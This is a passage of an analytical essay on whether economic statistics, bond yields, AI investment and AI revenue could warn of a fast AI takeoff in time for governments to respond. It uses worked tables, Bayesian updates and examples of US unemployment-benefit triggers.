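The next table compares four takeoff lengths with the detection delays from earlier sections. It assumes that a response takes 12 months and that the decisive event comes at the end of the takeoff, which gives the statistics the most time to provide a warning. Months count from the start of the takeoff, and the last three rows allow a year for diffusion.

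| What AI does to the economy | Figures clear in | 4-month takeoff | 1-year takeoff | 3-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs at once, visible in weekly claims | Month 1 | 9 months too late | 1 month too late | Warning, 23 months to spare | Warning, 107 months to spare |
| Growth jumps by 10 points at once | Month 6 | 14 months too late | 6 months too late | Warning, 18 months to spare | Warning, 102 months to spare |
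| Growth rises by 3 points after a year | Month 19 | 27 months too late | 19 months too late | Warning, 5 months to spare | Warning, 89 months to spare |
| Growth rises by 1.5 points after a year | Month 36 | 44 months too late | 36 months too late | 12 months too late | Warning, 72 months to spare |
| Growth rises by 1 point after a year | Month 73 | 81 months too late | 73 months too late | 49 months too late | Warning, 35 months to spare |

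No statistic warns of a takeoff that lasts a year or less. Weekly unemployment claims come close for a one-year takeoff, but only if AI puts huge numbers of people out of work as soon as it exists. In a three-year takeoff, the statistics give warning if AI raises growth by about three percentage points or more within a year, with only five months to spare.

A ten-year takeoff lasts longer than the detection delay in every row, but the delay in the last row gives only an even chance of detecting the rise. Reaching an 80% chance takes 46 quarters, or eleven and a half years, and the takeoff would be over by then.

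Even if governments had prepared well enough to act within three months, only the top two of the five rows would give warning of a one-year takeoff. In a four-month takeoff, even the fastest response would finish only as the takeoff ended.

The statistics could also give warning in time if weaker AI raised growth before the takeoff began, as Christiano expects. The months in the "too late" cells show how far ahead of the takeoff that AI would have to exist. For a three-point rise in growth to give warning of a four-month takeoff, the AI causing it would have to exist at least 27 months before the takeoff starts. Davidson's 2023 model allows for this, because a four-month final stage could follow years in which AI could already do a large share of cognitive work.

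Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do research projects that take people months. Suppose AI research became fully automated then and a four-month takeoff followed. For GDP figures to give warning, the AI that raises growth would have had to exist by about spring 2026, and growth would have to rise by three percentage points by about spring 2027. If the takeoff lasted a year, both dates would be eight months later.

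The models differ on which column is most likely. Davidson and Houlden's results give the first two columns a lot of the probability, but they apply only once AI research is fully automated, and three years of progress in AI may not be enough for a decisive event. Chan and colleagues' 17 months would be long enough for a warning from weekly claims, but not from GDP. The AI Futures forecast gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts more than three years, in which case a strong rise in growth could be clear in time.

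The six-year explosion is the most favourable of the fast cases. In the single-equation version, growth is three percentage points above normal after three years, the rise is clear in the statistics about seven months later, and the response is complete almost a year and a half before the explosion. This assumes that the decisive event does not happen before output explodes, but software research would be fully automated from the start of the simulation.

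## What quiet statistics should do to a forecast

No official statistic would warn of a takeoff that lasts a year or less, so normal figures are weak evidence about whether one is coming. They are better evidence about a slower takeoff. To learn from a quiet year, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely normal figures would be if a fast takeoff, a slower one, or neither were coming.

### Bayes' rule

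Bayes' rule turns that question into arithmetic. For each possible future, multiply its earlier probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that future were the real one. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products:

new probability = (earlier probability × chance of the evidence in that future) / sum of all such products

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of transformative AI within three years, split evenly between a gradual takeoff, in which capabilities climb over several years, and a fast one. Statistics are "quiet" if growth, productivity and employment all look normal today. The numbers in this example are invented but not arbitrary. A gradual takeoff due within three years should usually have started to raise growth already, while a fast one should leave few traces this early. Even with no takeoff, the figures occasionally look odd for other reasons.

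| Future | Earlier probability | Chance of quiet figures | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 20% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 7% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 22% |
| No transformative AI within three years | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 70% |

The products add up to 0.81. The chance of transformative AI falls from 40% to about 30%, and fast takeoff accounts for three quarters of that 30%.

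Quiet statistics mainly make a gradual takeoff less likely. Its probability falls by thirteen points, which are split between a fast takeoff and no takeoff, and the fast takeoff gains only two of them. The odds of a fast takeoff against no takeoff barely change, from 1:3 to 0.95:3. Even if quiet figures ruled out a gradual takeoff completely, the chance of a fast one would rise only to 24%.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

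| Change | Gradual | Fast | Neither | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 22% | 70% | 30% |
| Quiet figures very unlikely in a gradual takeoff (0.05) | 1% | 24% | 75% | 25% |
| Quiet figures likely in a gradual takeoff (0.8) | 18% | 20% | 63% | 37% |
| Quiet figures less likely in a fast takeoff (0.5) | 8% | 14% | 78% | 22% |
| Earlier probabilities: 35% gradual, 5% fast | 15% | 6% | 79% | 21% |
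| Earlier probabilities: 5% gradual, 35% fast | 2% | 35% | 63% | 37% |

The last two rows differ the most. Two people who start at 40% and see the same figures should end up 16 points apart if one expected growth to speed up first and the other didn't.

The 0.3 is also an average over possible arrival dates. Suppose a gradual takeoff is equally likely to end in transformative AI in the first, second or third year, and the chances of quiet figures today are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.65 respectively, which average 0.3. Seeing quiet figures then lowers the probability for each year from 6.7% to 0.4%, 1.6% and 5.3%. This nearly rules out a gradual takeoff that finishes in the first year but only slightly lowers the probability of one that finishes in the third. A forecast for the next twenty years should hardly change.

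A forecaster also can't apply the same update every time a new figure comes out. Doing it twice with the original numbers would cut the chance of a gradual takeoff from 7% to 2.5%, but that would be valid only if the second reading were independent of the first. It isn't, because a one-year average shares three of its four quarters with the one-year average from the quarter before.

### Gradual progress without growth

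In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one commenter objected to treating a quiet economy as evidence for a discontinuous takeoff. Because economic figures don't measure how fast AI capabilities are improving, the commenter would instead shift belief from "slow takeoff with economic consequences" to "slow takeoff without economic consequences".

The 20% for a gradual takeoff can be split into 15% in which the economy responds early, with a 0.1 chance of quiet figures, and 5% in which it doesn't, with a 0.9 chance. The average chance is still 0.3, so the total is unchanged. After quiet figures, the two parts become 2% and 6%, so most of the remaining probability of a gradual takeoff is on the kind without an early economic response. A forecaster with the opposite split, 15% without an early response and 5% with one, would end up with a 36% chance of transformative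 AI instead of 30%.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises a related objection. If governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools for years without getting rich, and Christiano's definition does not cover that case. The objection seems right, and it makes quiet statistics less informative than the original example implies.

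Quiet statistics are also only one piece of evidence. Other evidence would bring the forecaster back from 30% to 40% if it were only about 1.6 times as likely when a takeoff is coming as when it isn't. Signs that AI progress has sped up, such as a faster rise in benchmark scores, could plausibly be that strong, even after allowing for gaps in the data.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus examined the data more systematically to see whether information technology was about to push economic growth past a point after which growth would keep rising. He concluded that it wasn't. Nordhaus (2017), a draft with data up to about 2015, sets out the model and the tests.

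Everything turns on whether computers can stand in for other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between information capital (computers and software) and labour is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering, as in the weak-links model. If it is above 1, firms use more and more information capital, which the economy can produce in any quantity. In the model,

output growth = capital's share × (growth in capital + yearly improvement in capital) + labour's share × growth in labour

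As capital's share of income rises, capital's faster growth contributes more to the growth of output. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. He counts 20% annual growth as the singularity, and the simulated economy reached it when capital earned about 80% of income. With a constant workforce, the capital stock would have to grow by 15% a year to produce that growth, since 0.8 × (15% + 10%) = 20%.

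Each test checks something the model predicts on the way there:

| Test | Finding | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital substitute easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | – |
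| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Productivity is surging unmeasured in industries that use IT | Negative | – |

The dates assume that capital's share keeps rising at its earlier pace of 0.47 points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. A decade of further data has hardly changed this projection. BLS's latest labour share is 53%, which leaves about 47% for everything else, and a rise of another 33 points at the same pace would take 70 years.

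Straight-line extrapolation, however, is a poor guide to a process that is expected to accelerate. The model also leaves out automated research. *Failed Singularity Model*, from Overcoming Bias, points out that the model's growth speeds up even though its rate of innovation never changes. The tests therefore measure signs of a slow transformation driven by the accumulation of computers. Someone running them a year before a software-driven fast takeoff would probably get much the same results as without one, so those results should have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that case.

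The fourth test looks for a rising ratio of capital to output, but transformative AI may even lower that ratio. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the test because, in an economy where machines do most of the work, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more output, so the ratio would fall. Nordhaus expects it to rise because he counts capital in efficiency units, so that a computer twice as good counts twice. Because these predictions conflict, a slowly falling ratio does little to rule out transformative AI.

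### The Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped his tests would become a running scoreboard, and the Stanford lab's Transformation Tracker is the nearest thing to one. It uses three of his six tests (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital) and adds series such as electricity generation. The lab compares each series with simulations in which its trend went flat after 2010. It classes a reading in the top fifth of the simulated range as "mild" or "strong" evidence, one in the bottom fifth as "contradictory" and anything else as "neutral".

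On 1 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six series neutral, four mild and two strong:

| Rating | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity growth; TFP growth; energy consumption; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics; the same measure for the highest-scoring industry |

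In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) put the count at seven, three and two. Real interest rates were the only series to change, and the lab still described them as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

The supply-chain measures track how much of the money spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. Suppose a server costs $100. The manufacturer spends $60 of that on chips, and $42 of the $60 goes to the owners of capital at the chipmakers and their suppliers. Half of the remaining $40 goes to the manufacturer's own capital owners, so the measure is 62%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour at any stage. For electronics, the industry where that would matter most, the measure is flat or slightly falling.

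The overall count is weaker evidence of transformation than it first appears. None of the twelve series is rated contradictory, and six are rated mild or strong. If every series had stayed at its 2010 level and the series were independent, about 2.4 would be expected in each group, and six or more mild or strong ratings would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But this compares the data with trends that stopped in 2010, so the result mainly shows that several trends continued. The series also overlap, which makes similar ratings more likely, and the lab itself still sees "no decisive evidence".

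The three direct measures of growth are all neutral, while most of the change is in what businesses own and who earns the income. That pattern is consistent with firms still paying for a technology, but also with an investment boom that fails.

### False alarms

A rating is informative only if it would probably have been different without AI. Capital's share fails that test because it was rising long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In Nordhaus's data, it had risen by about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and faster since 2000. He didn't know why, though he noted that some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error. Software and R&D have a similar history, with intellectual property already gaining ground in his figures, which stop in 2012. If capital's share would be rated "strong" with probability 0.9 in every future, the rating shouldn't change anyone's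 forecast.

Computing equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to its level of the early 2000s. Explosive growth did not follow the last time the share was that high.

Rising prices could also produce a false signal. The tracker values these assets at current cost, so more expensive chips or software raise their share even if firms own no more of them. Carollo and colleagues find that data-centre demand has sharply raised the price of memory chips and that software prices have risen too. AI would be the cause of the higher share, but a shortage of memory chips doesn't show that AI is transforming the economy.

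In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, wrote in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, though he said that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the GDP growth he cited, and noted that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He may still turn out to be right, but BLS has since put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.3%, and in July his own lab still rated labour productivity neutral.

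Jobs for young workers are harder to judge. The lab follows 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still find the gap among young workers after allowing for interest rates and remote work. However, another study attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work. A Danish study finds the same pattern by age but no link to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI.

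If this is a real effect of AI, it would still not show up in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and workers in the most exposed occupations made up 38%. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, the gap of 5.8 points a year affects under 3% of workers and lowers total employment by about 0.16% a year.

The pandemic complicates this, because it disrupted hiring, hours and investment shortly before generative AI arrived. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) adds the Iran war as another disturbance. It also gives the example of Stack Overflow, where programmers now ask far fewer questions. Chatbots have certainly contributed, but the site was declining long before they arrived.

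False alarms make unusual figures weaker evidence of transformative AI. In the original example, unusual figures have a probability of 0.7 in a gradual takeoff, 0.1 in a fast one and 0.05 if neither happens, so seeing them raises the chance of transformative AI from 40% to 84%. If ordinary disturbances made that probability 0.3 both in a fast takeoff and with no takeoff, seeing unusual figures would raise the chance only to 53%.

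### Comparing the costs

How much a forecaster should worry about false alarms depends on what happens afterwards. Say that preparing for transformative AI costs 1, and that being prepared avoids a loss of L if it arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if

probability × L > 1

At 40%, preparing is worthwhile only if L is more than 2.5, and at 30% only if L is more than about 3.4. The quiet figures therefore change the decision only if L lies between those two values. Someone who thinks a missed warning is ten times as bad as a false alarm should prepare in either case.

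However, this treats all the futures alike. In a gradual takeoff, a government can wait for the figures to change and may still have time to respond. In a fast takeoff it can't, so the case for preparing before any signal depends mostly on the chance of a fast takeoff. Quiet figures raised that chance slightly, from 20% to 22%. On this reasoning, a quiet year is a good reason to delay measures for a gradual transition, but no reason to delay those that must be ready before a sudden one.

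Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the harms of preparing too little and too much in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers checked it. Preparing too little could leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards. Preparing too much can create compliance costs that favour large companies and stop some research from starting. Those losses are diffuse, and nobody can count the inventions that didn't happen. Sarma and colleagues also warn that treating one mistake as far worse than the other can justify almost any amount of precaution. The formula has the same weakness, because a large enough L makes any probability high enough to act on. They favour spending on things that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as government expertise in testing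 AI systems, because a false alarm would then waste little.

### Whether forecasters have moved

There is little sign that any prominent forecaster has changed a timeline because of macroeconomic data. Sarma and colleagues note that two well-known people gave later dates in late 2025 and call these changes healthy responses to evidence, but they don't mention output or employment as the reason. Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described human-level AI as a decade away.

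By contrast, other forecasts moved earlier while the economy looked ordinary. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more robust signals than projections of GDP and jobs, but they rated how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict.

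Nordhaus derived a date from economic data, but he had no earlier forecast to revise. Phil Trammell, an economist who works on the Stanford tracker, comes closer to checking other people's forecasts against the figures. He contrasts the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data, in which he sees little evidence of a rapid wave of automation, with the prediction that machines will soon do nearly everything people can.

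For some forecasters, ignoring the figures is close to correct. Kokotajlo thinks the decisive event will probably come before growth speeds up. Someone with similar expectations, represented by the table row with a 35% chance of a fast takeoff, is off by only three points if they leave their forecast at 40%. Ignoring the figures is hardest to justify for people who expect growth to speed up first and also expect transformative AI within a few years. In the row that matches their view, a year of ordinary statistics should cut the forecast roughly in half.

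## Asset prices, AI investment and AI revenue as earlier economic signals

Output, productivity and employment change only once AI affects the economy. Interest rates and investment depend on what people expect, so they could move years earlier, before transformative AI exists. That would remove diffusion time from the timing test, and bond prices are available within seconds.

### Why interest rates should rise first

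*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, people lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

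The simplest version of the relation is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), g is growth in consumption per person, and σ is people's willingness to shift spending over time. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience and adds directly to ρ.

With ρ at 1%, the relation gives these real rates:

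| What people expect | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% growth | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 1% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction | 5% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 30% growth | 61% | 31% | 16% |

The yield on a long-term bond reflects expected interest rates over its whole term. Suppose σ is 1 and investors are certain that growth will jump from 1% to 30% in eight years. A ten-year bond would then yield the average of eight years at 2% and two at 31%, which is 7.8%. If investors gave the jump only a 20% chance, the yield would be about 2.9%, or 0.9 points above normal. Even a modest probability should therefore be visible in bond yields, provided that nothing else moves them by a similar amount.

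Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of the argument with inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly because their payments rise with prices. They also used ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts from a larger group of countries. When professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one point, its real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in the changes in real rates. No country in the data had expected growth near 30%, so applying the result to transformative AI requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

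Most of the evidence on how people would respond to expecting extinction comes from individuals' responses to their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. The evidence for whole populations is thinner. Schooling rose in Sri Lanka after deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953. Across 19 OECD countries in the 1980s, national savings rates tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war more likely, but that is only a correlation.

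Share prices are a less reliable guide than interest rates. A company's shares would be worthless after extinction, a government might seize the profits of transformative AI, and the developer might not be listed on a stock exchange. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future profits. In a simple model, a share that pays a growing dividend is worth the dividend divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate (r − g). With σ at 0.5 and growth of 1%, r − g is 2%. If growth rises to 2%, r − g becomes 3% and the share loses a third of its value.

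### Yields fell when new models came out

If investors were pricing in transformative AI, good news about AI should push bond yields up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, starting 10 to 15 trading days before the release. The decline averaged more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and persisted about six weeks after the release.

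To test whether chance could explain this, the study measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After adjusting for the number of bonds checked, the probability of such a large move by chance was about 4% over the 15 trading days on each side of a release. Over 30 trading days on each side, it was about 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

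They then sorted the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed around each release. The date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. Yields did not change by a statistically significant amount around the other 13.

In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, either extinction or boundless abundance, is less likely. To explain the data, each of the 30 releases would have had to cut expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points in total. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI lowered investors' growth expectations that much, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. They conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves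 assets with no direct connection to AI. That may be right, but it doesn't help a forecaster much if nobody knows whether rising or falling yields are the warning.

One explanation is that investors expect only a few people to gain. The economist Caleb Maresca models this case in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the return on safe assets falls to near zero. A rough example has two groups, each doing half the spending. The owners of AI increase their spending by 23% a year, while everyone else's shrinks by 1%. Total spending grows by 11%, but the second group expects to be poorer and so wants to save. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, that group would accept a real rate of zero. The result holds only if the owners don't borrow heavily against their future wealth, because that borrowing would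 push rates back up.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. That would fit Maresca's account if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but other readings are possible.

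Another explanation for falling yields is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have proposed this, and their *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, in The Two Cents, questions whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. If their explanation is right, the cost of insuring against a US default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost.

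New products could also break the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly lets people buy more of what they already have, an extra dollar in the future is worth less to them, so they have less reason to save. But if it brings things that money can't buy today, such as ten more years of healthy life, people have a good reason to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that in this case the prospect of growth might not raise real rates, though the prospect of extinction still would.

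### Where real rates stand

Real rates have risen since the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the natural rate, which is the short-term real rate once temporary shocks have passed. Their four estimates rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. That is about what the 20% chance in the earlier example would produce, and a rise of this kind counts as "mild" evidence on the Stanford tracker.

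However, AI is a poor explanation for it. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, so it began before ChatGPT made investors pay attention to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch also added up the changes in three-day windows around different kinds of news:

| News | Average change in the natural rate |
|---|---|
| Government budget news | +0.23 points |
| AI model releases | −0.28 points |
| Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 points |
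| All days | +1.16 points |

The three kinds of news together account for a fall of about 0.3 points, so the net rise on other days must be larger than the total rise. Investors may learn about AI gradually, from company results or from using it at work, and three-day windows would miss that. The rise also happened in many other countries, which suggests a global cause, such as less trade and investment between countries.

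Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, raised his estimate modestly because he expects higher productivity. Warsh, the Fed's chairman, thinks AI will hold inflation down, which implies a lower rate. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares today with the productivity boom of the 1990s and concludes that real rates are now lower than they should be if another lasting boom is coming.

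### Whether investors would know, or act

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in a blog post, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

Investors who think the market is wrong can normally profit by betting against it, and their bets correct the price. Someone who expected real rates to rise could sell borrowed long-term bonds and buy them back more cheaply later. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond rose from 2% to 5%, its price would fall by about 58%. But the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, and until then the seller has to keep paying to borrow the bonds. If nobody else changes their mind until AI has already transformed the world, the winnings arrive when people are dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. In that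 case, investors have little to gain from correcting the price.

The bet is more attractive in a gradual takeoff, because other investors would see the change coming and the seller could profit early. Interest rates are therefore likely to give the best warning in a gradual takeoff, when GDP would also give some. In a sudden takeoff, rates would respond early only if many investors expected it.

### Investment comes before productivity

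Spending on data centres counts towards GDP when companies build them, whether or not they ever earn a return. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) describes AI-related investment as a large share of recent US growth. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates lagged behind.

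The contribution to growth depends on how much AI investment changes, and not on how large it is. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at $100:

| Year | AI investment | Added to growth if everything is made at home | Added to growth if half is imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | – | – |
| 2 | $2 | About 1 point | About 0.5 points |
| 3 | $4 | About 2 points | About 1 point |
| 4 | $4 | 0 | 0 |
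| 5 | $2 | About −2 points | About −1 point |

GDP measures only domestic production, so imported chips add nothing to it when they arrive. In year 4, companies invest as much as before, but this no longer adds to growth. Someone who took the growth in year 3 as the first sign of transformative AI would have seen only the spending to build for it.

Investment comes before productivity gains, because companies have to order chips and construct buildings before AI can do more work. It also reflects what those companies expect. The economists Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, whose work Andrews and Farboodi describe, argue that AI spending by large technology firms, combined with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. Bond yields do not clearly imply the same expectations. Companies building data centres may be more optimistic than bond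 investors.

### Dating an automated coder from revenue

Revenue is a better test than investment of whether AI is useful, because it comes from customers who chose to pay for AI. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. It was $30 billion in the spring, and if that growth continued, revenue would rise roughly tenfold in a year. But $65 billion is only about 0.2% of US GDP, and a company's sales can grow very fast at that size without changing GDP much.

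The AI Futures Project's takeoff model starts when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. One way to guess when such an automated coder will arrive is to extend the revenue trend to the level that its developer would be earning by then:

years to go = ln(revenue at that point / revenue today) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The table starts from $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The revenue levels are illustrative, because nobody knows how much a company would be earning when it built an automated coder.

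| Revenue when the automated coder arrives | Revenue doubles each year | Triples each year | Grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |
| $1 trillion | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2027 |
| $3 trillion | Early 2032 | Early 2030 | Spring 2028 |

Small changes in the assumptions move the date by almost five years. Growth normally slows as a company gets larger, so the growth in the last column is probably too fast. The method also assumes that revenue rises because AI gets more capable. But a company can earn more by taking customers from rivals or by adding chips it was short of, and it can earn less from a better product if competition drives prices down, as happened with computers. If the price of a task halves and customers buy twice as many, revenue stays flat while twice as much work gets done.

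Most importantly, the method assumes that revenue and the ability to automate coding rise together. But a developer that uses an automated coder only in-house earns no direct revenue from it. Revenue is therefore a better guide to when AI will be widely useful than to when a particular company will finish automating its own research.

### A takeoff inside one company

Suppose a company keeps a new system to itself for six months, customers then take three months to buy enough of it to visibly change the company's revenue, and the revenue figure becomes public a month later. The signal would arrive in month 10. If governments need 12 months to respond, they would be ready in month 22, nine months earlier than in the original GDP example. That is soon enough for a three-year takeoff but too late for a one-year takeoff.

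The company might also sell less as its research accelerated, because customers and automated researchers compete for the same chips. Moving a tenth of the chips that serve customers to research might cut sales by a tenth. If the company's revenue was tripling every year, that drop would equal a little over one month's growth, and outsiders would probably mistake it for an ordinary weak month.

Investment might not give a signal either, because the company could start with the chips it already had. If it later needed more, spending would rise only after the research had been accelerating for months.

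Bond and share prices can respond as soon as information leaks. The yields that Andrews and Farboodi studied began to fall before the AI models were public, and outside testers had early access to at least some of those models. But investors can't price in what a company successfully hides, so outsiders would depend on a disclosure or a leak, and it would make more sense to watch for those directly.

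### What a bubble would look like

Investment, share prices and revenue would also rise in a speculative bubble. Investors bid up AI companies because others are doing so, the companies spend the money on data centres, and the spending raises GDP. Revenue is harder to inflate, but some customers are start-ups that pay for AI with their own investors' money, and they would stop buying if that funding ended.

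Interest rates wouldn't necessarily reveal an AI bubble. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, an AI boom enriches households that save much of any extra wealth. Their savings push interest rates down, which supports high share prices and more investment. Low rates alongside heavy AI spending could therefore mean that the boom is sustaining itself, and they are weak evidence of how capable the technology will become.

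A crash would be just as easy to misread. Spending on data centres would fall and pull GDP down, while researchers could keep working with the chips already installed. US technology shares collapsed in 2000, but the productivity surge that began in the mid-1990s continued until 2004.

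## Policy triggers tied to economic data and to AI capabilities

A government that waits for a warning before debating its response may run out of time, even if the warning is early. A policy trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a measure when an indicator crosses a set value. It shortens the response time in the timing test because the debate has already taken place. In the original illustration, the figures were clear in month 19 and the response took another 12 months, finishing in month 31. If a law had already set out the measure and an agency had been ready to carry it out, the response might have taken two months and finished in month 21.

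A policy trigger can be tied to an economic statistic or to a measure of what AI systems can do. The US has half a century of experience with triggers tied to economic statistics.

### Extended unemployment benefits

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970, a programme called Extended Benefits has added weeks automatically when unemployment in a state is high. Congress can also add weeks by passing a law, but that is less reliable. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the emergency programme of the Great Recession lapsed five times. Pandemic programmes lapsed for only a few days in December 2020, yet about 185,000 Californians who ran out of benefits could not claim again until March.

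The automatic programme has several possible triggers, and states choose whether to adopt the optional ones:

| Trigger | Indicator | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | Insured unemployment rate, 13-week average | 5% | At least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured unemployment rate, 13-week average | 6% | None | 13 |
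| Optional | Total unemployment rate, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 110% of its level in either of the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Total unemployment rate, three-month average | 8% | At least 110% of its level in either of the past two years | 20 |

The insured rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. It comes out weekly with a two-week lag, while the total rate is monthly and often several weeks late.

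The insured unemployment rate worked well as a trigger at first in 2020. According to Brookings' *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes*, the first three states switched on extra weeks of benefits on 26 April, a month after the first record claims figure. By the end of May, 42 states and the District of Columbia had followed, and eventually every state except South Dakota did.

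The speed came from the size of the shock. If the insured rate starts at 1.2%, its 13-week average takes four weeks to reach 5% after a lasting jump to 14%, eight weeks after a jump to 8%, and eleven after a jump to 6%. A jump to 4.9% would never bring the average to 5%.

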